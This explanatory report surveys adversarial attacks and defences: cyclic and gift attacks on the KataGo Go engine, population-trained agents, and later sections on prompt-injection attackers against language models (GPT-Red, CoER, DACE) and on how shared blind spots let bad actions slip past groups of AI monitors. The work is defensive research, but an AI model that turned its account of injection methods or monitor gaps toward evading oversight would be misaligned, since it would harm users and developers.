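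The trained adversary's low win rates against the other two engines limit this conclusion. It won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits but only 6.1% and 3.5% against the others. If a server chose one of the three engines at random for each game, the adversary would win about 36% of the time. Variety would therefore protect well against an attacker that has trained on one engine and cannot adapt, but much less against a person like Pelrine, who can adjust the plan to the engine he faces.

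The rates were low partly because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, and so kept predicting the wrong ones. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may also be harder to lure into forming a ring, or better at evaluating one. Training an adversary directly against each engine would help separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues did not do this.

Transfer varied even between versions of KataGo. An adversary that beat the strongest network also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier, weaker version. As the passing adversary trained against the strongest network, its win rate against the quarter-way version fell to around 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own weaknesses.

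The team's expert looked at why the earliest version survived a forerunner of the cyclic attack. That version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group under attack. It did not seem to judge the dangerous positions any better. A low transfer rate can therefore hide a misjudgement that two engines share, and an attacker who learned to work around the defensive moves might still exploit it.

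## Three ways of defending Go engines and how each failed

The cyclic attack was an unusually clear target for defenders, who knew what it looked like and how to stop it. Even a beginner could be told to capture the adversary's small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Tseng and colleagues give other reasons why Go should be a favourable game for building a robust agent: the best engines play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and an engine can become harder to exploit without playing worse.

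"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" tested three defences by training new attackers against each, using Wang and colleagues' method. Successful attacks needed more computation than before, but new attackers still beat every defended engine, and an amateur could have avoided the losing mistakes almost every time. Searching longer helped the engines correct these mistakes less than it should have, since they needed more search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat copies of themselves.

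To save computation, most of the new attackers started from a finished cyclic adversary. A few started from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, which left them freer to learn a different one.

### Training on positions from the attack

David Wu, KataGo's developer, began the first defence in December 2022. KataGo continued to learn by self-play, but 0.08% of its games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. Go players online found more arrangements of stones that KataGo misjudged. Wu added these, the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent, and the original adversary could no longer win.

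New attackers could beat KataGo despite this training. The table shows their results against three versions of KataGo, each with more of the training than the one before. Wang and colleagues trained the first attacker, and Tseng and colleagues trained the others.

| KataGo version | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
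| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

Training each attacker took 6% to 13% as much computation as training the version it attacked, including the computation used to train the earlier attackers it started from.

The gift attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier position, and does not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, then needs to capture one in return but can't, because that would repeat an earlier position. The adversary can then rescue a group that had been dead. The adversary that found this attack had started from the early, non-cyclic version.

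In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's online summary of its results, KataGo's developer explains the error as overgeneralisation. The same shape is common in ordinary games, where it is usually harmless because the stones were played in a different order. In the attack positions, the network makes the same predictions whichever version of the superko rule applies. The damage is only two or three moves away, so a deeper search finds it more easily than it finds a cyclic capture. Earlier versions of KataGo misjudged these positions too, so the weakness was probably not a side effect of the latest training.

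In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December version. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0% in 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker from May 2023 and trained it further against the new version. This took 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation used to train that version of KataGo, and produced the attacker in the last two rows of the table. The attacker was still improving when they stopped training it.

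That attacker also won 35% of games against the December version at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against that version. The attacker built for the December version had won only 27%, so the 27% figure understated how exploitable that version was.

This defence varied the starting positions but not the opponent. KataGo still played both sides of every game, and the added positions covered only errors that were already known. None of them would have led it to explore the superko shape before an attacker did.

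### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence trained the engine against actual adversaries.

1. Begin with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary.
2. Train the engine until its results against the adversary stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.
3. Freeze the engine and train the adversary further, until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its budget.
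4. Return to step 2 with the new adversary.

Tseng and colleagues completed nine rounds. The engine also kept learning from stored games against all the earlier adversaries, which resembles fictitious play and probably helped prevent forgetting. With at least 16 visits, each version usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and every earlier one. At 256 visits, it won more than 95% of games against its latest training opponent, though rarely all of them.

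Three attackers that were not used in training did much better against the final engine than its eight successive training opponents and their common ancestor did. A developer who tested the engine only against those nine would have considered it largely secure.

| Attacker | Starting point | Engine's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | Eighth adversary | 4,096 | 59% |
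| Ninth adversary | Eighth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| First separate attacker | Early, non-cyclic version | 512 | 81% |
| First separate attacker | Early, non-cyclic version | 4,096 | 4% |
| Second separate attacker | Original cyclic adversary | 512 | 91% |
| Second separate attacker | Original cyclic adversary | 4,096 | 5% |

Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much computation as training the engine, counting the earlier adversaries it built on. The two separate attackers, which never played the intermediate engines, took about 5% and 9%. Both still learned cyclic attacks, even the one whose starting point didn't use them.

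The defence can fail even when the engine searches deeply. The ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against an engine with at most 512. The separate attackers had low win rates at 4,096 visits because they had not found a weakness that persists under deep search. A stalled attacker is also weak evidence that a defence works. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for the equivalent of a few hundred days on one processor before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits.

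The defence helped somewhat. Neither separate attacker's success carried over to high visits, whereas the original adversary's had quickly done so against the undefended engine. But at low visits, the first separate attacker learned to exploit the defended engine sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended one.

The defended engine also became weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits. KataGo's main training run includes a much smaller share of adversarial games, and Tseng and colleagues say they were more willing than Wu to accept a loss of ordinary playing strength.

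### How different the nine adversaries were

The adversaries were less varied than you might expect from a group of nine. Each began as a copy of its predecessor, so all nine descended from the original cyclic adversary. They also shared one network design and one training method, and all won by capturing a ring.

Their rings did differ. The first of the nine built a small living group inside the ring, and the second a very large one. The fourth, fifth and sixth surrounded territory of their own and let the engine invade it, which cut off the group that would end up inside the ring. The seventh and eighth added kos, positions where the players could recapture a single stone forever if the rules allowed it. The ninth placed a small diamond of stones in the middle. A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but what the engine learned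 from one variation did not reliably carry over to the next.

The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries were also weak, doing poorly against the engines they were trained to beat once those engines used 16 visits or more. They had probably become stuck on a mediocre strategy, since the ninth adversary later beat all the same engines. So in several rounds the engine practised against an attack that barely worked. As in Guo and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, learning to beat a weak attacker gave little protection from a strong one.

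KataGo's developer, in the comment on *Beyond the Board*, explains that successive adversaries may cover few of the possible flaws because an adversary that has found one winning flaw gains little by finding others. It therefore tends to settle on one or two, more or less by chance. The range of possible flaws is enormous because rings differ in size, how solidly the stones connect, the empty spaces inside them, how many liberties each group has, and whether a ko is involved. Ten features with only two values each would give 1,024 combinations, and nine adversaries would sample very few of them.

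The experiment therefore tested the engine against many opponents with limited variety. It does not show how the engine would have done after training against nine adversaries that had separate starting points or used different attack methods. Tseng and colleagues name the two main gaps their results reveal as diversity in training and the failure of defences to generalise from one attack to the next.

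### The low cost of defending against a known attack

Although no defence held, the engine learned to handle any fixed attack with relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the engine. The fourth adversary, for example, took the equivalent of 1,195 days on one processor to train, and the engine then learned to beat it in the equivalent of 12 days.

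This imbalance helps the defender less than it seems to, because the defender can't train against an attack until somebody finds it, and an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. But it does mean that the difficulty of finding attacks, rather than of learning from them, limits this kind of defence. Tseng and colleagues think an engine might become fully robust if it could train against enough attacks. They suggest developing methods that find attacks with less computation, so that a defender could train against a much larger and more varied collection.

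Training such a collection would take a lot of compute. The nine adversaries in the experiment averaged about 570 processor-days each, so fifty would take around 28,000, more than the roughly 21,700 used to train the 2022 version of KataGo. Starting each one from scratch, to make them less alike, could take about four times as much, judging by the original cyclic adversary.

### Replacing the convolutional network

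The third defence replaced the engine's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. KataGo and the other engines known to be vulnerable use convolutional networks (in two cases this is an assumption, because their code is not public). A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information needs many layers to cross the board, whereas a transformer can compare distant points within one layer. KataGo adds shortcuts that summarise the whole board, but Wu had still suspected that its network learns a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings.

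Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer engine from scratch by self-play, using a method otherwise much like KataGo's. Training took 563 processor-days. The engine was weaker than a convolutional one given the same amount of computing, but it won two of three games against professionals. The team estimated that it reached the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at that setting.

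The original cyclic adversary won only 2.5% of games against the transformer engine at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against that engine, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again using a ring. A human expert could also carry out the attack. The transformer engine misjudged rings even on 11 by 11 boards, so the size of the full board is not the only source of difficulty.

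Just adapting the attack took about 410 processor-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer engine. If the engine had trained for as long as KataGo, the attack might have needed more compute or worked less well. Still, the result shows that two very different network designs can share a weakness.

A design that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks has given more encouraging results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presented ResTNet, which alternates the two kinds of block, and compared a ten-block version with a purely convolutional network of the same depth.

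| Measure | Convolutional | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the original cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging which stones in a ring position survive | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Win rate against four KataGo networks | 53.60% | 60.90% |

For the first row, Ju and colleagues took 24 positions in which a ring had already formed and played each one 30 times, for a total of 720 games. ResTNet lost far fewer of these games and was also stronger at ordinary Go.

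The adversary in the ResTNet games had been trained to beat KataGo, not ResTNet, and it still won almost a quarter of them. Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine also did well against that adversary at first, but lost most of its games to the adapted version. The starting positions and search settings differ, so the two sets of win rates are not directly comparable. ResTNet may be harder to exploit than either pure design, but this experiment cannot establish that.

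### Whether self-play is to blame

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause, and they suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An engine that plays only itself has no other opponent to make it explore, so it may settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

This conjecture rests on eliminating one alternative, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie with deep learning more generally. Testing it would require training two engines that differ only in whether they play against themselves or against a varied population, then attacking both. None of their three defences provides that comparison.

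The ResTNet experiment offers some evidence that self-play is not a complete explanation. Both networks in the table above learned from a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional one still lost 70% of its games to the cyclic adversary. Those games started with rings already on the board, so they suggest that a network can misjudge rings without self-play training, but they don't show how easily the adversary could have lured the network into forming one.

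Wu's explanation fits both cases. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he attributes the error to rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail when a group loops back on itself, which happens too rarely in training for the network to learn the exception. On this view, a varied population would help only if some of its members built such groups often enough. Sensible players with different styles might not, because they seldom have a reason to.

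### KataGo in 2026 and the defences still untested

KataGo itself has now moved to transformers. On 29 July, the project's public updates, KataGo (2026), announced the first official release to support them and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August, the project uploaded the first transformers to its main training run and began switching self-play to them. By 15 September, training was going well, although the developers believed a problem in the training process was still holding the networks back.

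These updates mention no test against cyclic attacks. The project's ratings can't replace one, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, even though the project varies the networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason not to assume that the new networks are safe, but it isn't strong evidence that they are vulnerable, because they are much stronger than that transformer and have a different training history.

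Wu told Go Magic that hand-added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large ring, liberties and kos will still defeat the network. People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

For a more general solution, Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that search for weaknesses during training. They name PSRO and DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego by a form of self-play designed to approach a Nash equilibrium. They also suggest continually updating the engine while attackers probe it, so that it is never a fixed target.

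The nine rounds resemble a simple form of PSRO that uses one attacker at a time and doesn't calculate which mixture of attackers the engine should face. A fuller version would keep every attacker as a live opponent and could start new ones from different points. It would still depend on training an attacker good enough to find the next weakness, which is the step that limited the nine rounds.

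## Populations tested against new attackers in small games and language models

All nine adversaries in the Go experiment descended from a single attacker, so the experiment could not show how well a population with separate starting points protects an agent. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two much smaller games. They trained an agent against a population of opponents, froze the agent, and then trained new attackers to beat it.

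### Eighty opponents in Laser Tag

The procedure has five steps.

1. Create one agent to protect and n opponents. The opponents share an architecture and an objective, and differ only in random seed.
2. Freeze the agent and train every opponent to beat it.
3. Freeze the opponents and train the agent against all of them.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until every participant has trained for 25 million timesteps.
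5. Freeze the finished agent and train new attackers against it for up to 50 million timesteps.

For comparison, Czempin and Gleave attacked ordinary self-play agents that had also trained for 25 million timesteps. Because results vary by chance between training runs, they trained five agents for each setting and three attackers for each agent.

In Laser Tag, a grid game with light beams, an attacker needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to start beating a self-play agent, less than 60% of the agent's own training. Training the agent against a population of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally increased the time the attacker needed. The results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew, but with 80 opponents the attacker needed nearly twice as long as it did against the self-play agent.

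This requires far more training from the developer than from the attacker. Training 81 participants for 25 million timesteps each takes about 2 billion timesteps in total, while the attacker's requirement rose from under 15 million to under 30 million. As a share of the developer's total, the attacker's training fell from just under 60% to about 1.5%.

Czempin and Gleave think the expense is often tolerable. A developer can limit how often outsiders query an agent, and many attackers have small budgets, though this probably would not stop a state. More self-play usually helps little once an agent has stopped improving, so a developer with spare computing power can use it to train a population instead. The experiment did not test other uses of that computing power, such as repeated rounds of attack and defence.

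Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the average attacker got worse after about 20 million timesteps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end of the experiment. This probably doesn't protect them, because an attacker can save its best version and stop there. Some self-play agents were easy to exploit and others were hard. Population-trained agents varied less, so one benefit of a population may be a lower risk of ending up with an unusually weak agent.

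### Two opponents in Simple Push

In Simple Push, two players move around a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Each player tries to be closer to the target than its opponent, but only one knows which landmark is the target. The uninformed player has to guess the target from the other's movements, which gives an informed attacker a chance to mislead it.

Attacks failed in the original game, so Czempin and Gleave let each player send the other one of 50 signals at every step. The signals do not affect the rules or the score, and a perfect player would ignore them. Attacks worked with 50 or more signals but not with fewer than 25. Against an uninformed player trained by self-play, the attacker scored almost twice as much as an ordinary opponent did.

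Training against two opponents removed most of the new attackers' advantage. New attackers then needed at least as much training as the agent to outperform its training opponents, and with twice as much training as the agent they did only slightly better than those opponents. Populations of 4, 8 and 16 gave no visible further benefit.

Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas players in Laser Tag can vary the details of theirs in many ways. They also think a little variety may be enough to neutralise the added signals. A single opponent might send certain signals whenever it makes certain moves, so the agent learns to rely on them. Two opponents trained from different seeds are unlikely to use the same code, so an agent facing both would do better to ignore the signals. In that case, adding a sixteenth opponent would make no further difference.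 The experiment did not examine what the agents had learned about the signals, so this explanation remains a guess.

If the explanation is right, the population size a game requires depends on how many different strategies the game allows, much as in the spinning top theory, and not directly on the size of the game. Developers rarely know the number of strategies beforehand, but they can find out when additional opponents stop helping by training new attackers against populations of several sizes, as in this experiment.

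Choosing opponents more carefully might reduce the number needed. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) pick opponents that produce different rankings of the agents they face, since such opponents must pose different challenges. In Pong and two chasing games, this gave stronger and more varied strategies than picking opponents by their behaviour. But the scores came from a tournament among the strategies the competing methods had produced, with no new attackers.

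### Several adversaries within one training budget

Czempin and Gleave gave every opponent a full training run. In an earlier experiment with simulated robots, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*) divided a fixed total amount of training among the adversaries. An adversary could disturb a robot's movements with a force of up to a quarter of the robot's own maximum.

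A robot walking east in a side wind illustrates the danger of training against a single adversary. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north against it and may fall over when the wind stops. With several adversaries, some pushing from the north and some from the south, it has to learn to walk carefully.

Robots trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against three adversaries generally coped with ones from other runs too. Swapping adversaries is a weaker test than training a new attacker against each robot, because the swapped adversaries had trained to disturb other robots. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore also measured performance with unfamiliar friction in different parts of the robots' bodies. The table shows average rewards over ten training runs.

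| Robot | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one increased Hopper's reward substantially and the other robots' rewards slightly, with no additional training steps. Randomising friction and weight during training did about as well for Hopper, with a reward of 1,636, but reduced Half Cheetah's reward to 3,656, well below its reward without such training.

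Hopper's robustness peaked with three adversaries, then generally declined as the number rose to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that dividing the same training among more adversaries left each one weaker. Poor training can't be the only cause of diminishing returns, however, because the benefit in Simple Push also stopped increasing at two opponents, even though each had trained fully. Czempin and Gleave offer a second explanation, that adversaries limited to small disturbances have fewer distinct strategies available.

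### The latest adversary against a pool of past ones

Training against old adversaries can also leave less time to train against the strongest current one. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller that turns two wind turbines to increase their combined power. The front turbine slows the air reaching the one behind, so angling the front one slightly away from the wind can increase the total. An adversary falsifies the readings for wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power.

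They compared three ways of training the controller:

- against the latest adversary only, discarding all earlier ones;
- against a pool of all earlier adversaries and random sensor errors, each equally likely;
- against one adversary that learns at the same time as the controller.

Quick and colleagues then played the best controller from each method against the best adversary from each method. The controller trained against the latest adversary did best, producing 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind even in its worst matchup. The worst results for other controllers included losses of 32% and 39%, the larger for one trained only with random sensor errors.

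In nearly every round, however, the pool's controllers did best when the sensors were accurate or had only random errors, although after round eight they also lost the ability to handle accurate readings. As in AlphaStar's shorter tests, training equally against all past opponents produced weaker agents but reduced forgetting. Equal weighting may explain the weakness in both cases, but the turbine experiment did not include a pool that favoured the hardest adversaries.

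These results are weak evidence for discarding old opponents. Each comparison covered five wind conditions, and Quick and colleagues warn that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results. The final adversaries also came from the three training runs, and no new adversary was trained against the winning controller.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI has used a population the other way round, training one attacker against many defenders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that searches for prompt injections. These are instructions that someone plants in a model's input, such as an email, to make it act against the wishes of its user or developer. GPT-Red also looks for ways to get models to answer harmful requests, but it had less training on this task.

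Each training game runs as follows.

1. The system chooses a task, a defender model and a goal for GPT-Red. It also chooses the part of the input that GPT-Red may change, such as one email or search result.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the attack, often several times.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. If this breaks the rules of the task, GPT-Red's reward is 0.
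4. The defender works on its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

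In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker with one opponent can keep repeating whatever works, but if it faces defenders that resist different kinds of attack, it has to find each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues report that adding many defenders encouraged the attacker to do this, but they give no measurements comparing the range of attacks with one defender and with many.

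An early version of GPT-Red was trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found against each one were replayed against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so GPT-Red had adapted them to particular models rather than relying on one method that beats every defender. This is evidence of variety in the attacks, but without a matching single-defender run, it does not show how much of that variety came from the number of defenders.

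### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its next production model. The defenders' variety could therefore help GPT-5.6 only indirectly, by making GPT-Red's attacks more varied. The table shows how GPT-5.6 did in four tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole type of task kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
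| GPT-Red in unfamiliar scenarios, with the chance to try attacks on GPT-5.6 first | Under 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for a 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's attacks through chat messages | 0.05% succeeded |

The last figure comes from OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026). *GPT‑Red* also reports one-sixth as many failures on the hardest chat benchmark as OpenAI's best production model had four months earlier, with no loss of general ability.

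The first row suggests that the other three make GPT-5.6 look safer than it is. Those tests deliberately included the strongest attacks, and grading errors would have kept even a perfect model from scoring 100%. Still, GPT-5.6 handled the familiar attacker's chat messages almost perfectly and failed far more often on material OpenAI had kept out of its training. The competition attacks are an easier test because people wrote them against older models.

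None of these tests used a fresh attacker as defined earlier. GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 during the test, which made it a harder opponent than a fixed list of attacks, but it had also produced the attacks used in training.

The results also don't establish whether the variety of defenders made GPT-5.6 more robust. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many other ways, and those predecessors had also trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. In a smaller comparison by Wallace and colleagues, defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that learned than when they trained against one that did not. That result supports training the attacker, but it doesn't show how many defenders the attacker should face. To test this, researchers could use equal computation to train one attacker against a single defender and another against many. They could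 then train two identical models, one on each set of attacks, and test both with a new attacker.

### One model in both roles

A changing opponent can provide some of the same variety as a large population. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one language model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model scores the exchange. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, so it cannot win by refusing everything.

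They prove that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible request is safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0. The defender can guarantee 0 by always refusing, so its equilibrium score must be at least 0. If some request led to an unsafe answer, with a score below 0, the attacker would gain by sending that request every time. This is impossible in an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

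The guarantee covers only what the judge model rates as safe. It also requires an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to reach in practice.

Self-play against a changing defender produced more varied attacks than training against a frozen one. When the attacker trained alone against a frozen defender, one tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics (a count that gives rare ones little weight) rose from 1.9 to 4.6. Another language model classified the tactics, so these figures depend on its judgement.

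Self-play also made the defender safer than training on a fixed set of attacks did. One benchmark's disguised harmful requests succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 16.9% of the time before training, 12.2% after training on fixed attacks, and 8.0% after self-play.

Attackers that adapt to the model's answers still often succeeded. Against the same self-play defender, an attack method that plans over several turns of conversation succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76% before training. It succeeded 80% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter version and 62% against the smallest version, which has 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues did not compare using one model as both attacker and defender with using a population of separate attackers, so the experiment does not show whether a population would have lowered these success rates more.

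### Rewarding rare kinds of attack

Another option is to pay the attacker for variety directly. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, combine 12 categories of harm with 10 styles of attack to make a grid of 120 cells. The attacker earns a bonus when a new attack spreads the stored attacks more evenly over the grid:

bonus = max(0, increase in entropy from this attack / largest possible increase from one attack).

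Entropy here measures how evenly the attacks are spread. If the grid had only three cells, with 6, 3 and 1 stored attacks, a new attack would earn a bonus of 0 in the first cell, 0.19 in the second and 1 in the third. The division keeps the bonus from shrinking as the collection grows. An unsuccessful attack gets half the bonus.

The defender also practises against old attacks. Yu and colleagues estimate how dangerous each one still is as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), where s and f are counts of its successes and failures. They reduce both counts by 10% every round so that recent results matter more. They also occasionally retest attacks whose danger is uncertain. They report that their method produces a wider range of attacks than earlier methods and a defender that better resists unfamiliar ones.

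Rewarding an attacker for covering the grid is more meaningful than rewarding it for new wording, since it can rephrase the same trick indefinitely. But the researchers had to define the grid beforehand, so an attack that fits no known style gets no credit for being new. Similarly, a diversity measure based on existing opponents in PSRO cannot detect a blind spot those opponents share.

### Past opponents for agents that use tools

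*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of a stored population in language models. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools for tasks such as shopping or banking while an attacker planted instructions in the tools' output. The attacker could watch the defender's actions and change its next attempt. The rows below show successive additions to the training, except the second, which is a separate baseline.

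| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Defender only, against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Attacker and defender together, latest versions only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| The same, with past versions of both as extra opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by imitation of stronger models | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against past opponents reduced successful attacks by only 2.4 percentage points. This figure is an average over three rounds of testing on the same trained models, so it does not measure how much the result would change if the models were retrained. In a separate single test, keeping past versions of both the attacker and the defender worked better than keeping past versions of only one.

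The last step made by far the largest difference. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models perform tasks while the stored attackers tried to mislead them, and the defender then learned to imitate the safe, successful runs. When the stronger models faced fixed attacks instead, the same defender fell for 9.0% of attacks after imitation, compared with 0.25% in the matching test. Unlike the fixed attacks, the stored attackers could adapt, so the difference does not measure the value of variety alone.

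Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it, which raised the attacker's success rate to at most 0.59%. This is the strongest result against a newly trained attacker in the language-model experiments, although the attacker started from one used in the defender's training and shared the defender's base model. The researchers note that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses that theirs missed. Repeated attempts also helped the attackers. With eight attempts per task from four stored attackers, at least one attack succeeded in 4.97% of cases.

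### Attack cost, coverage and remaining weaknesses

Defenders that did well against the opponents they trained with can still lose to a new kind of attacker. *DARWIN* (2026) tested publicly released defenders from two earlier projects, MAGIC and LSA, which had trained attackers and defenders against each other. Its attacker collects strategies in a growing pool instead of retraining a language model, and it succeeded more than 92% of the time against each defender. Neither project set out to test large populations, so the result is stronger evidence against co-training with a narrow set of attackers than against population diversity.

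The best-supported benefit of variety is that it makes attacks take more effort. The Laser Tag results show this directly, though the defense required very large resources. In Simple Push, adding a second opponent provided most of the benefit. There is also fairly good evidence that attackers discover a wider range of attacks when defenders are varied or changing, and a developer can train on the weaknesses those attacks expose.

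There is much less evidence that variety removes weaknesses altogether. Attackers in both small games got ahead after enough training, and no language-model experiment has combined a controlled change in variety with a new attacker from a different model family. Until one does, a developer who trains against a population should expect some weaknesses to remain and should treat the amount of training an attacker needs to find them as the main result.

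## How shared misses limit a group of monitors

A developer who expects some weaknesses to survive training can run several monitors and stop an action if any of them flags it. If what the monitors miss overlaps even slightly, many times more bad actions can get through than if their misses were independent.

### Three monitors with a shared blind spot

Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If the misses are independent, a miss by one monitor doesn't change the chance that another will miss the same action. All three then miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of bad actions.

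Now suppose that 5% of bad actions are invisible to all three. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, so it misses a share q of the remaining 95%, where

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, and so q ≈ 0.053.

If misses outside the blind spot are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501. This is about fifty times the previous rate, although each monitor is as accurate as before.

| Number of monitors | Joint miss rate, independent misses | Joint miss rate, 5% blind spot |
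|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0007% |

Adding a second monitor nearly halves the misses, but adding a fourth removes almost none, and no number of similar monitors can bring the joint miss rate below 5%. A much worse fourth monitor could help more if its misses were independent of the others'. Even if it missed half of all bad actions, it would catch half of those in the blind spot and cut the joint miss rate to about 2.5%.

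The correlation between two monitors' misses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the monitors miss exactly the same actions. For two monitors that each miss a share p of bad actions,

r = (share that both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Here both monitors miss the same 5.26% of bad actions, so the correlation between their misses is r = (0.0526 − 0.01) / 0.09 ≈ 0.47. This calculation has to use only bad actions because two perfect monitors would flag every bad action and no good one, so their flags would agree completely even though they share no errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows that mixing correct and incorrect cases can make accurate models look highly correlated for this reason.

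### False alarms and majority votes

Stopping an action whenever any monitor flags it also stops more good actions. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of good actions, and these false alarms are independent, three monitors stop 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97% of good actions, and ten stop 9.6%.

A majority vote stops an action only if at least two of the three monitors flag it, so it avoids most false alarms but misses more bad actions.

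| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, 5% blind spot | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Any of three flags | 0.1% | 5.01% | 2.97% |
| At least two of three flag | 2.8% | 5.76% | 0.03% |

If the monitors' misses are independent, majority voting lets through 28 times as many bad actions as the any-flag rule. With the shared blind spot, majority voting lets through only 15% more, while the any-flag rule still stops about 100 times as many good actions. A developer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore choose the any-flag rule and accept many false alarms for little extra protection.

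False alarms can also coincide. If half of each monitor's false alarms fall on the same good actions, the any-flag rule stops about 2.0% of good actions and majority voting stops about 0.5%. With this overlap, the any-flag rule stops fewer good actions than it would if false alarms were independent, and majority voting stops more.

### Averaged scores and the effective number of monitors

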